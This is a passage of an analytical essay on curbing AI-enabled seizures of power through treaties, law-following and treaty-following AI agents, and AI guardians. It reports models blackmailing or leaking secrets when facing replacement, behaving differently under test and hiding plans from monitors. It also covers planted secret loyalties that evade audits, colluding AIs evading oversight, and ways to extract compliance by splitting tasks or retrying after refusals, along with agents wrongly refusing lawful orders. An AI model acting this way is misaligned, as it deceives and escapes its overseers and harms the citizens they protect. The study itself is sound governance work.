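Treaties can also change what people expect of one another. Hoffman reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that ratification had much smaller effects than signing, and that entry into force had no effect. He suggests that treaties work mainly by socialising governments, though governments may also sign when they have already decided to change. Expectations matter especially in a coup, because a soldier or engineer who refuses an illegal order is much safer if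 others refuse too. A rule that AI must not help keep a parliament closed for more than thirty days could be useful even if no foreign government acted, because if everybody knew the rule, they would have a date on which to refuse together.

A treaty could also start with a few countries and add others later. Poirier and Hoffman report tentative evidence that treaties negotiated by larger groups have weaker effects, perhaps because the drafters weaken the terms to satisfy everyone. The consensus rule in the autonomous weapons talks gives drafters the same reason to weaken the terms. A few countries that supply essential inputs to the AI industry, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, could instead agree on strict rules and favour customers who accept them.

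Something similar worked for the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no binding limits on the chemicals that damage it, but the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. The protocol also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, so joining became more attractive as more countries joined. Finke cautions that AI moves far faster than ozone depletion, so he would want restrictions from the start.

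A suppliers' coalition would have power over every country that needs chips. To avoid dominating those countries, it would have to admit any country that kept the rules and give its customers a say in changing them. It would also need either American cooperation or a willingness to defy the United States, which already controls exports of the machines that print advanced chips on the grounds that they contain American technology.

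## AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Governments could also design the AI systems that work for them to refuse to help break a treaty. A leader who wanted to break it would then need an AI that would help, much as leaders have needed willing soldiers. This would be especially useful for promises about a government's own citizens, because enforcement would not depend on other states retaliating.

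An agent here is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for agents that obey domestic law. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) extends the idea to agents that do what a government asks unless doing so would breach a designated treaty.

Both papers contrast their agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to whoever they work for and break the law whenever that is advantageous. A henchman would still obey many laws, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. But it would not fear prison or betray its boss for a lighter sentence, and its owner could erase its memory. A henchman working for a government might also break a treaty without orders if it judged that the government would benefit. Other states could not easily tell this from a violation the government had ordered,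 so even a government that had acted in good faith might struggle to prove it. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite research in which machines went along with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

### From a treaty to a refusal

The states would first agree on a text. It could be much longer than an ordinary treaty because agents can read thousands of pages quickly. It might set separate rules for individual military bases, or rules that apply only if somebody invents a particular technology. But diplomats would still have to negotiate every page, and a longer text leaves more room for contradictions. The text would not have to be legally binding on states, since agents could treat a voluntary declaration as a strict rule. Maas and Olasunkanmi mostly leave the content to governments, but one of their examples is a limit on agents supporting coups.

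Developers would then train the agents on the treaty or have them consult it before acting. Maas and Olasunkanmi sketch how this could work in a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

Suppose a president who expects to lose next month's election orders the government's AI agents to cancel it by locking the electoral commission out of the voter register and telling polling staff to stay at home. An agent would first check whether the order, or any step in carrying it out, might breach the treaty. It would find the relevant clause and work out what the clause could plausibly mean. If doubt remained, it would consult other international law or the rulings of a tribunal. It would then estimate how likely a breach was and refuse if the risk was higher than the treaty allows. It might suggest something lawful instead, such as asking a court whether the constitution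 permits a delay.

A president who wanted to break the treaty could divide the work among many agents. Suppose the treaty tolerates a 5% risk of a breach, and ten agents each get a task that seems to carry a 4% risk. All ten would go ahead, although the chance that at least one task is a breach would be about 34% if the risks were independent. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that every agent in a team might consider its own part lawful while recognising that the overall result is not. Agents would therefore need to know what the whole plan is for, and the treaty would have to make them refuse harmless-looking tasks that serve an unlawful plan.

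Other states would also have to check that the agents in use are the ones they approved. Inspectors could compare a deployed model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, with those of the approved version. Agents could also connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare a random sample of their legal judgments with another agent's. This would be less intrusive than reading a government's orders, but it would miss a second set of agents on undeclared computers, or agents run for the government by a friendly company. This gap is serious because a few hundred chips might be enough to watch a small country.

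### How an agent would interpret the treaty

Under the Vienna Convention, interpreters must read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They must also consider the parties' later agreements and practice, and other relevant international law. If the meaning is still unclear, they can consult the negotiating records. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that nothing in the convention explicitly requires an interpreter to be human. An agent's reading would guide its own behaviour and would not bind anyone else.

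These rules could decide the president's case. The definition of illegitimate power suggested earlier covers the use of AI to disable a public body that could dismiss the leader. Read literally, it might not cover this order, because the electoral commission cannot dismiss a president, and the voters, who can, are not obviously a public body. An agent that considered the treaty's purpose would conclude that the clause exists to stop leaders from escaping removal, and would refuse the order. The drafters should still mention elections explicitly, because an agent trained to serve the president may favour the literal reading.

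Government lawyers already tend to look for the defensible reading of a treaty that most favours their state. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that ignored their interests entirely, so two countries' agents might apply the same clause differently. Such differences may be tolerable for a customs rule but not for a ban on cancelling elections.

States could also tamper with the evidence that agents rely on. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published as many as 10,000 articles of pro-Russian propaganda a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. A government could flood the internet with false reports that the treaty's parties had always accepted cancelled elections. To guard against this, agents could rely only on authenticated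 records, and the treaty could give a human tribunal the final say on its meaning. The tribunal could also rule on hypothetical cases in advance.

### Responsibility, loopholes and private agents

Suppose the agents carry out the order and the president claims that nobody told them to. A state is responsible for what its officials do in that capacity, even if they disobey instructions. Its responsibility for AI is less clear. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codified these rules, commented that people must play some part in anything that counts as a state's act. Maas and Olasunkanmi think that deploying or instructing an agent could be enough. They would hold the state responsible because the agent depends on the state's computers and the state can stop it at any time. They see no need to make AI a legal person, which might blur the state's responsibility.

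Agents could exploit the same uncertainty. An agent might reason that it can ignore the treaty because the treaty binds only states, and it is neither a state nor an official. A company could already make a similar argument about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which affects it only through national law. The drafters could close this loophole by naming the models the treaty covers and declaring that their actions count as the state's.

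Maas and Olasunkanmi largely set aside privately run agents. This is reasonable for a first test, because companies cannot join treaties, but it leaves out much of the danger. The head of an AI company could use unrestricted agents to seize power, and the president could get a campaign contractor to send the messages to polling staff. The paper briefly suggests that states could require companies to use treaty-following agents, or accept responsibility for every agent operating from their territory. A treaty on AI-enabled power would need at least the requirement on companies.

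### Domestic law and company rules

A law-following agent would not need a treaty to refuse the president's order to cancel the election. If the constitution requires the election and no lawful procedure allows a delay, cancelling it is illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents in government to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, concentrate on government because courts struggle to punish officials after they break the law. They point to legal immunities, pardons and the government's greater resources. Few of the more than forty scholars at the workshop disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human staff. The law-following AI proposal would also give AI legal duties of its own, which treaty-following AI does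 not require. Some participants worried that this would draw attention away from the developers.

AI companies have written rules too. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs, as a soldier or official might. It judges legitimacy by whether people gain power through a fair process, remain accountable and act openly. It absolutely forbids only a few things, including helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control, and it names Anthropic among the groups that might try. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says less about coups, but it rules out helping with persecution or mass surveillance and says that OpenAI will not let people use its models to erode participation in civic processes.

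Company rules can cover a power grab even when it is legal. But a company can change its rules at any time. Anthropic's constitution also does not fully apply to some of the company's specialised models, so it does not settle how a model built for an army would behave.

The table shows how each kind of agent should respond if it works as intended, using the treaty clauses suggested earlier and assuming they mention elections.

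| Order | Treaty-following agent | Law-following agent | Agent under company rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel an election that the constitution requires | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Delay voting for two weeks after a flood, with a court's approval | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Carry out a valid constitutional amendment, passed by a loyal parliament, that abolishes elections | Helps, unless someone used AI to coerce or deceive parliament | Helps | Probably refuses |
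| Find and jail peaceful critics under a valid new law | Refuses | Helps | Refuses |

### Whether the agents would really refuse

An agent must recognise that an order is unlawful before it can refuse it on those grounds. Models have become much better at legal work. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later o3 earned several A+ grades. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe an experiment in which AI-written arguments were entered anonymously in a leading international law competition in 2025. They received average to superior scores, including a few that were nearly perfect. The judges praised their organisation but found the legal analysis lacking. In another experiment, legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the right method for identifying customary law but did not use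 it. All these models are well behind those of late 2026, so a lack of legal knowledge probably won't be the lasting obstacle.

Models that know the rules can still break them. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite tests in which leading models, faced with replacement or a change in their company's goals, blackmailed people or leaked secrets, often despite direct commands not to. Some models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Reading an agent's written reasoning may not reveal such behaviour, because the reasoning does not always match how the agent reached its decision. When researchers trained models not to write down plans to misbehave, the models learned to hide the plans.

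Although none of these models was helping a dictator, a model that disobeys direct commands when its goal is threatened might also ignore a treaty that conflicts with that goal.

Even if agents almost always refuse to break a treaty, the president could get one to comply by asking repeatedly. If an agent refuses 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, 100 attempts give the president a 63% chance of getting at least one agent to comply. Real attempts would not be fully independent, but small changes in wording can change a model's answer, and a fresh copy has no memory of the last refusal. Agents should therefore report serious refusals to a court or the legislature, so that the president cannot keep trying in private.

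In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) consider it essential to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before entrusting them with government power. The models that resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets would not have met that standard. Maas and Olasunkanmi thought the agents of 2025 were probably still too unreliable for their own scheme. Newer agents should have to pass such tests before they get control of elections or weapons.

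### Changing the law or the agent

A leader with a loyal parliament can make an unlawful order lawful by changing the law. Existing law may also be too weak. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Tom Davidson of Forethought said that current American law might allow the military to program robots to just follow the president's instructions. A treaty is harder for one government to change than its own laws, which gives treaty-following agents an advantage, but the government could still withdraw.

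A state could also retrain its agents, hire a less scrupulous supplier, or download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. O'Keefe and colleagues expect strong demand for agents that will break the law, because every legal limit on an agent makes it less useful to somebody. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may refuse to take part in things it considers wrong but should not resist retraining. The rule against resisting is sensible, since an AI that fought correction would be dangerous if its judgment were bad. But it also means that whoever controls the training can remove the refusals.

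The treaty could require the legislature and several other parties to approve each new version of the agents before it gets access to weapons or the voter register. Replacing the agents would then take time and alert people outside the president's circle. With the election a month away, a delay of a few weeks might save it. The approval requirement would do less to stop a leader who began replacing agents and officials years earlier.

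### Refusing a lawful government

Agents will also refuse orders they should obey. After a real flood, an agent might block an election delay that the electoral commission had requested. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues warn that a weapon that wrongly refused to attack a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying on it. They also note that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws, and that automation could make rules much harsher than legislators intended.

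False alarms would also make the reports of refusals less useful. If a government gave its agents a million orders a day and they wrongly refused one in a thousand, a court would receive 1,000 mistaken reports daily and might overlook the report of the president's order among them. This is a reason to limit refusals under the treaty to a few grave acts and to keep a judge on call to overrule mistakes.

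The government should also keep enough human staff to do essential work when agents refuse, so that a mistaken refusal would cause a delay rather than a disaster. Carrying out an unlawful order would again require the cooperation of people who could refuse, although a president might find enough loyal staff for a small task.

### Who decides what the agents refuse

Whoever trains the agents gains power over the governments that use them. The trainer chooses whether the agents read laws literally or by their purpose, and how much legal risk they accept. A company that trained every government's agents could effectively decide which emergencies justify postponing an election. It might also give the agents a secret loyalty that they conceal by answering every test correctly.

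Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the parties could test agents on many cases until everyone accepts the results, even if nobody can tell how the agents reach them. The parties could also publish the agents' standing instructions. As a further safeguard, agents from several independent suppliers could judge the most serious orders and send any disagreement to a court. This would spread the power to interpret the treaty among companies, judges and governments. On the democratic view of domination, citizens would also need a say in which orders the agents must refuse.

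Refusal may still not stop a coup. Davidson argued on AXRP that plotters could succeed if just 10% of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to them and the other 90% did nothing during the crisis. Agents that only refused to cancel the election would likewise not reopen polling stations that the president's supporters had closed. They could also restore the commission's access to the register or disable the plotters' drones, but they would then be using power over people on their own judgment, which raises the same fears as a guardian does.

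## A single AI guardian

A guardian would look for violations of the law and stop them, whoever committed them. By contrast, an AI agent that refuses an unlawful order leaves everyone else free to carry it out. People have proposed designs for guardians since at least 2001, mostly to protect humanity from runaway AI and other dangerous technology. Only some of the designs address people who use AI to dominate others.

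### The main designs

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, predicted that a benevolent superintelligence would probably appoint itself "Sysop", short for system operator, and become the single operating system underlying everything people did in the solar system. He reasoned that if many superintelligences each ran their own community, one would eventually attack and destroy everyone who lacked impregnable defences. If every community had such defences, a cruel ruler could torture trillions of victims behind them and nobody could intervene. The Sysop would prevent both the attacks and the torture, and otherwise not interfere. People could do anything with their own property, but if someone tried to turn theirs into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the property would stop responding.

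The programmers would give the AI its moral starting points, and the AI itself would decide whether to become the Sysop, doing so only if it predicted that this would be best. Asked what would happen if the Sysop went wrong after an immense time, Yudkowsky (2001) replied in the mailing-list post *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* that nobody would program it to stop, but that it would give up the role if it concluded that the role had failed.

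A Sysop is one kind of singleton, the world order with a single top decision-maker mentioned earlier. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says that a singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic and a world dictatorship would both qualify. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, so that people hardly noticed it. Bostrom thinks singletons could be good, bad or neutral. One advantage he lists is that a singleton created early enough could stop a state or small group from gaining a decisive technological lead and using it against everyone else.

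Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, wanted a temporary guardian because he feared individuals would be able to do more and more damage with less and less money and skill. His AI Nanny would be smarter than people, perhaps by as much as people are smarter than apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. It would work to end disease and scarcity, and block any technology that threatened its work. Within 200 years it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI. In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also considers a version that would hold back vastly superhuman AI forever.

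*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises several guardians that the physicist Max Tegmark described in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). The gatekeeper interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from building another superintelligence, but this holds back technology forever. The protector god secretly makes people happier while preserving their feeling of control, and many doubt that it exists. The benevolent dictator also makes people happier, but it does so openly and enforces strict rules. The dictator sounds worse than the protector god, but people would at least know who was responsible for decisions they objected to.

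In *AGI and lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how an institution run by AI could keep its founders' goals for a long time. It would store the goals in one or more AI minds. When a hard case came up, it would start several fresh copies of the original mind, give each a different account of the facts and have them discuss the answer. It would also regularly reset its AI staff to versions it had tested, so that their values had little time to change. The goal could be to keep future decisions democratic or to make everyone revere one religion. They argue that such an institution is feasible, but say much less about whether anyone should build it.

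In one ending of the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), American and Chinese AIs jointly design Consensus-1, a guardian that people expect to keep the peace between the two countries. But both AIs are misaligned, and Consensus-1 actually enforces a bargain between them. A later scenario from the same group, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, also includes a Consensus-1. According to a reader's comment on LessWrong's copy, this version lets one AI use up to 25% of the resources in space and another up to 50%, leaves the rest for people to distribute, and enforces these limits with robotic police. The scenarios show how governments could sign a treaty while somebody else wrote the enforcer's mandate, though they are not evidence that this will happen.

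| Guardian | What it may do | Who writes its mandate | Can people amend it? | Rules or only vetoes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Stop abuse and aggression | The AI, from moral starting points its programmers supply | No, though it may give up the role | Mostly vetoes |
| Machine singleton | Anything from basic security to taxation | Its creators, or the people who live under it | Depends on the type | Either |
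| AI Nanny | Watch the world, control robots, end scarcity, block technologies | Its developers, ideally through an open international process | They can suggest that it has misread its goals | Rules for up to 200 years |
| Gatekeeper | Prevent another superintelligence | Its creators | Apparently not | Vetoes |
| Protector god | Intervene secretly to make people happier | Its creators | Not while it stays hidden | Rules in secret |
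| AI-run institution | Pursue its founders' goals and defend itself | A dominant group or coalition | Only in ways the founders allowed, such as by vote | Either |
| Consensus-1 | Enforce a bargain over power and resources | Two rival AIs, behind a treaty between governments | No | Rules |

### What enforcement requires

Suppose a guardian's only job is to stop anyone from seizing or keeping power illegitimately with AI. It would need at least four things.

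A guardian would need to detect violations. Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant institution might only have to watch for weapons of mass destruction, rivals of similar strength and people leaving for space. Preventing domination takes more monitoring, because a few hundred chips could be enough to spy on a small country. A guardian would have to know what small data centers were doing and for whom, and it might end up reading everyone's messages to check for government surveillance.

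The guardian would also need superior force. To stop a coup in the United States, it would have to defeat whatever part of the American military had joined the plot, and a machine able to do that could overpower most other countries. Remotely switching off the plotters' AI chips would be less violent, but it would fail if they had removed the off-switches.

An AI guardian would need to interpret the rules. If a president closed parliament after a real terrorist attack, somebody would have to decide when the emergency became a coup. Fresh copies of an AI judge could vote to remove random errors, but every copy would share any mistake in the original. If the guardian deferred to human judges instead, those judges would control the strongest force on Earth.

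Finally, the guardian would need to resist takeover, because a usurper could gain more power by capturing it than by capturing anything else. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing copies in many places and using error-correcting codes to prevent accidental changes. These precautions would also obstruct reformers unless the designers gave them a way to change the guardian.

A guardian with a narrow mandate can still be powerful. The gatekeeper has only one task, but to do it reliably it must be able to inspect every laboratory and defeat any army that protects one. Even a guardian that could only block technologies it considered dangerous would have great influence over medicine, energy and war.

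### The case for a guardian

Supporters give different reasons, but the best argument for using a guardian against AI-enabled power goes roughly like this:

1. Rivals cannot trust one another to give up the power that AI offers.
2. Any human enforcer strong enough to make them do so could become corrupt.
3. People could build an AI that is impartial and stays that way.
4. Such an AI could enforce limits that treaties cannot.

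Together, these premises suggest that a guardian would protect people better than a treaty could. They do not show that anyone should build one, because its drawbacks might outweigh that protection.

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic defence of the first premise in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people with no common power to fear live in a state of war, since each has reason to strike before the others do. Their promises to each other are only words if nobody can enforce them, so he concluded that people should submit to a sovereign who can.

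Hobbes thought states needed a sovereign less than individuals do. He observed that kings point weapons at one another but protect their subjects' work while doing so. Individuals are in more danger because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. AI could put states in a similar position if a country that was slightly ahead could disarm the rest before they could respond. Hobbes's argument for a sovereign would then apply to states too. But the argument is too strong as a general claim, since the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply and still kept some arms agreements that they could verify, without a sovereign to enforce them.

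Distrust is also an obstacle to building the guardian. If China thinks that an American proposal for a cap on AI is a trap, it is very unlikely to trust its security to a machine built partly by Americans. A supporter could answer that rivals would need to cooperate only once to build a guardian, whereas a treaty needs their cooperation every year. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems that represent all their interests, then arm those systems to enforce the compromise. Needing to cooperate only once is an advantage, but each side would then be staking its security on having found every flaw and hidden loyalty before the machine was switched on.

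Goertzel accepted that his Nanny would need either unusual cooperation between the most powerful governments or some party that installed it without asking anyone. The critic in the thread *The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* expected other groups to use unlimited violence against anyone who tried. Another participant thought that a guardian could succeed only through diplomacy and that building enough trust would take decades. If so, the guardian would arrive too late for the dangers of the next few years.

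The second premise is easy to accept, since police chiefs take bribes and generals stage coups. But human enforcers can also refuse orders, and their unreliability has ended many bad governments. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. This suggests that people remove dictators more often than old age does. Perfectly loyal enforcers would eliminate that safeguard. Corruption is also a reason to divide power among several enforcers, so it doesn't by itself favour giving all the power to a machine.

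### Could an AI be impartial?

The argument depends most on the third premise. Yudkowsky and Goertzel both attributed corruption by power to human psychology. Yudkowsky argued that people evolved an innate tendency to abuse power because doing so helped their ancestors, and that an artificial mind need not have it. But he said his case for a rapid rise to superintelligence holds only if power corrupts humans alone.

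Today's language models make that claim harder to rely on. Evolution didn't shape them directly, but they learn from human writing, which is full of people scheming to get and keep power. Some models have blackmailed people in tests.

An AI might also seek power without humanlike greed. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to acquire resources and protect itself. Goertzel replied that this applies mainly to AIs competing with equals, and that the Nanny would have no equals. His reply is unconvincing, because extra resources help with most goals even when an AI has no competitors. His design also requires the Nanny to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job. An overcautious Nanny could treat any research into replacing it as such a threat.

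Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that making a Nanny safe would require solving most or all of the problems involved in making a superintelligence friendly, according to *Nanny AI*, a LessWrong reference page. This would be a more basic difficulty because Goertzel's case assumes that a Nanny would be significantly easier to build than a friendly superintelligence, which would have to keep its goals while radically redesigning itself.

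Finnveden and colleagues give better reasons to think that a guardian could be easier to align. It might need only human-level intelligence, and its values would not have to match its founders' exactly. A dominant institution could also ban less safe AI, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to test its own. But it would gain this last advantage only after becoming dominant. The first guardian would have to be trustworthy before it took control, while rivals were still racing to build something stronger.

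People would also need to know that they had succeeded. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which two leading American models spend a week investigating each other with full access to memories and logs. One is secretly hostile. It has already deleted the worst evidence against itself, and it draws attention to everything suspicious about its accuser. The human scientists cannot tell for certain which model to believe. The scenario assumes AI far more capable than today's, but a guardian able to restrain a superpower would also have to be far more capable than today's AI.

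Even a perfectly honest guardian could not be neutral about everything. It would apply the same rules to everyone, but someone would have to choose whether those rules protected the Aztec priest or the person he sacrifices. The guardian could settle that question only by using values that people gave it or that it worked out for itself.

The fourth premise is plausible if the third is true. A guardian could stop a violation in progress without waiting for a Security Council vote, and it could protect dissidents whom no foreign government cared about. It could also act before a cheating state had won, when punishment would still matter. But more enforcement would not always mean better protection, because a guardian that enforced a bad emergency law everywhere would leave people nowhere to escape to.

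### One power or several

Immanuel Kant also wanted to end war, but in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he preferred separate states, even at the risk of war, to a universal monarchy that absorbed them all. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so such a monarchy would become a soulless despotism and eventually collapse into anarchy. He recommended a federation of free states instead.

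AI weakens one part of Kant's argument. Distance makes it hard for an emperor to know what his governors are doing, but an AI guardian could run copies of itself in every province and enforce the same law in all of them. That would prevent the collapse, but it would also make the despotism last longer than that of the monarch Kant feared, who would eventually have grown weak.

Bostrom writes that if a state ruins its economy today, competitors can overtake it, its citizens can emigrate, and reformers can point to a better-run country. None of this would help under a bad world singleton, because there would be no competitor and nowhere else to go. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it. This would help reformers compare ways of life, but it would not protect them if the singleton turned against all of those societies.

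In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people are insecure under both anarchy and hierarchy, including Hobbes's sovereign, and can escape both through mutual restraint. His main example is the early United States, where the states formed a union but kept their own militias, so that neither the states nor the federal government could easily dominate. That arrangement ended in civil war, so it does not guarantee peace.

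For AI, mutual restraint could mean dividing a guardian's four requirements among different bodies. One group of countries might run the sensors that detect illegal training, another might hold the off-switches, and an independent court might interpret the rules. AI could assist all of them without any one system controlling the whole process. This arrangement would be slower than a Sysop and would need much more agreement, but no single failure would give anyone control of everything.

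Pettit's account of domination also counts against a sovereign guardian, even one that never makes a mistake. Yudkowsky may be right that omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness, but a guardian restrained only by its own good character would still dominate people.

A supporter might reply that a guardian with fixed rules is like gravity, which restricts people without dominating them because it has no will. The comparison would work for a simple device that prevented any chip from joining a cluster above a certain size, but not for a system that decides what counts as aggression or an emergency, because such a system exercises judgment over people. Good intentions would not reduce that system's power to interfere, but physical limits on what it can do would.

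Popular control would help too, but Goertzel's version is weak. His Nanny would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. No vote takes place, so the Nanny must guess what people would think. The limit also does little to protect an unpopular minority. If the Nanny closed the temples of a religion with a million followers, most of the world might not object.

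### Who can change it

The 2023 critic called a guardian suicide partly because humans would have no "edit access", meaning they could not change its software or goals. The Sysop and Consensus-1 come close to this, but other designs do not. Bostrom allows a singleton whose inhabitants set its goals, and Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution that changes only through sources such as democratic voting. The obvious reply to the critic is therefore to build a guardian that people can edit.

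But then whoever controls the editing controls the guardian. A president who wanted absolute power would need only the password instead of a loyal army. Someone raised this objection with Goertzel, asking whether the developers would secretly tell the Nanny to obey them alone. He answered that the fear of being captured and tortured by people who suspected them might deter the developers, and that an open, democratic process would reduce the risk. But people might just as well use the threat of torture to get a real password from honest developers.

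If nobody can edit the guardian, nobody can steal a password and change it, but nobody can correct its mistakes either. Goertzel answered only "Oops" when he imagined a critic asking what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the launch.

Supporters could soften this dilemma in several ways, such as giving the guardian a narrow mandate at first. A guardian that only prevented large illegal training runs would do less damage through a mistaken view of religion than one told to make people happy. This works best if its physical powers are narrow too. Sensors and off-switches would be enough for that task, whereas a robot army could be used for almost any other. But without an army, the guardian could not stop a state from removing its switches.

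An expiry date would limit how long a mistake could last. Suppose that somebody has a 0.5% chance of capturing the guardian each year. Over 200 years, the chance of at least one capture is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Over 20 years it is about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they give a reason to prefer short terms. Power also has to return to people when the term ends, but Goertzel's Nanny would hand it to a more intelligent AI. It would be safer if hardware outside the guardian's control automatically ended its authority unless human institutions renewed it. Rivals might still prepare to race as the end of the term approached.

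Humans could be required to get several institutions to agree before amending the guardian. Suppose nine institutions vote on changes. Each has an independent 10% chance of falling under the control of someone who wants to capture the guardian. When the guardian needs correcting, each has an independent 80% chance of voting for the correction.

| Votes needed | Chance that the captor has enough votes | Chance that the correction passes |
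|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61% | More than 99.9% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 98% |
| 9 of 9 | 1 in a billion | 13% |

On these assumptions, a simple majority nearly solves the problem. In reality, the institutions would not be independent. One government might control five of them, or a single blackmail campaign might reach all nine. Worse, they might rely on the guardian for information about whether it needed correcting. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog made a similar complaint about the project's scenario, calling it an "illusion that the Humans remain the Admins". The institutions would need their own investigators and a way to enforce their decision if the guardian ignored it.

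The remaining option is several guardians that watch one another. Yudkowsky's worry about many superintelligences applies here, because each added guardian could turn out to be an aggressor. They might also collude. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a Chinese AI evades its developer's monitoring to talk to a stolen American one, and the two, both misaligned, agree to work together. Independent developers and different designs would make collusion harder, though perhaps not impossible.

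Several guardians would also need a rule for disagreements. If any of them could use force alone, the worst one could start a war. If they all had to agree, capturing one could stop the others from acting during a coup. Majority rule avoids both problems as long as most of the guardians stay independent and honest. Majority rule among human institutions would depend on the same condition.

The easiest guardian to justify is therefore one with limited powers. It would have sensors and off-switches but no army. Several independent bodies could amend it, and its authority would end unless they renewed it. It might stop a company from secretly training a model that would give the company a decisive advantage, but it could not protect people from a superpower that was willing to remove the off-switches and fight.

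## Treaties, law-bound agents and a guardian compared on the same cases

The three protections fail in different situations, which is easier to see when we compare them on the same cases. We assume that the treaty contains the clauses suggested earlier, that the government's AI agents refuse orders that would breach the treaty or domestic law, and that a guardian is already running. The limited version of the guardian has only sensors and off-switches for AI chips, while the armed version can defeat an army.

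### A leader replaces soldiers and officials

Forethought imagines how such a takeover might begin. A popular president announces that AI will take over work throughout the executive branch, and demands that it put presidential orders first and check only minimally for illegality. Officials resign and the media object, but judges under pressure let the plan go ahead. At this point nobody has seized power. Davidson explained on AXRP that this kind of takeover is so gradual that people tend to call it a coup only near the end.

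The treaty would help early, because the president breaches it by deploying AI that serves one person, long before robots surround parliament. Auditors could find the breach in the contracts, and opposition politicians could go to court. Other countries in the treaty could stop selling the country chips. But the judges in this scenario have already given way, and if the country is the United States, its suppliers may be too frightened to act. The understanding between Trump and Xi would not help. According to Rediff, Bessent said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and a president who personally commands every robot meets that condition.

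Law-bound agents would refuse the first clearly illegal order, such as jailing opposition leaders without charge, and report it to a court. But the president's plan is to avoid buying such agents. Forethought points out that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own, so a company could refuse to change them, at least until a rival offered more obedient agents.

The limited guardian could switch off the data centres that run the president's agents. This might also stop pension payments and hospital bookings, and the president may already have removed the switches. An armed guardian could clear the robots from around parliament, but it would first face the difficult decision of whether an elected president's reorganisation of the civil service had become a coup. If it acted too soon, it would itself be overthrowing an elected government.

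### A company plants a secret loyalty

Nothing visible happens at first. The models write reports and plan budgets well, and the governments that bought them are pleased.

An experiment by Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, suggests that ordinary testing might miss a model's secret loyalty. They trained small open-weight models to encourage violence that would help a particular politician if the user already held extreme views, and to behave normally otherwise. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it. Auditors who questioned the models without knowing which politician was involved never found it. Even when they knew the name, no standard method exposed the loyalty in more than 17% of attempts.

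Inspecting the training data worked better. When about 3% of the data was harmful, an AI reviewer read 100 random samples and gave three its highest rating for concern. One of those three had been planted, which would be enough to start an investigation. The auditors might have done better if they could have looked inside the models, but a cleverer attacker might also disguise the data.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that one deployed frontier model systematically consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This may be a warning sign, but it was not necessarily a secret loyalty, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines as both deliberate and undisclosed.

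The treaty does best here, because it gives auditors the training data before any government deploys the model. This check fails if the company shows them a cleaned-up copy. A LessWrong post, *how much should we worry about secretly loyal ais*, notes that senior executives have direct access to the systems that train the models. If the check fails, the rule on several suppliers would limit the damage.

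Law-bound agents do worst, because the company can plant a loyalty to its head in the agents themselves, which would then refuse illegal orders from everyone else but not from the head. A guardian with permanent access to every laboratory could watch the training as it happened. But one of the same few companies would probably train the guardian too, and a loyalty planted there could give whoever it served control over every country at once.

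### A leading state dictates terms

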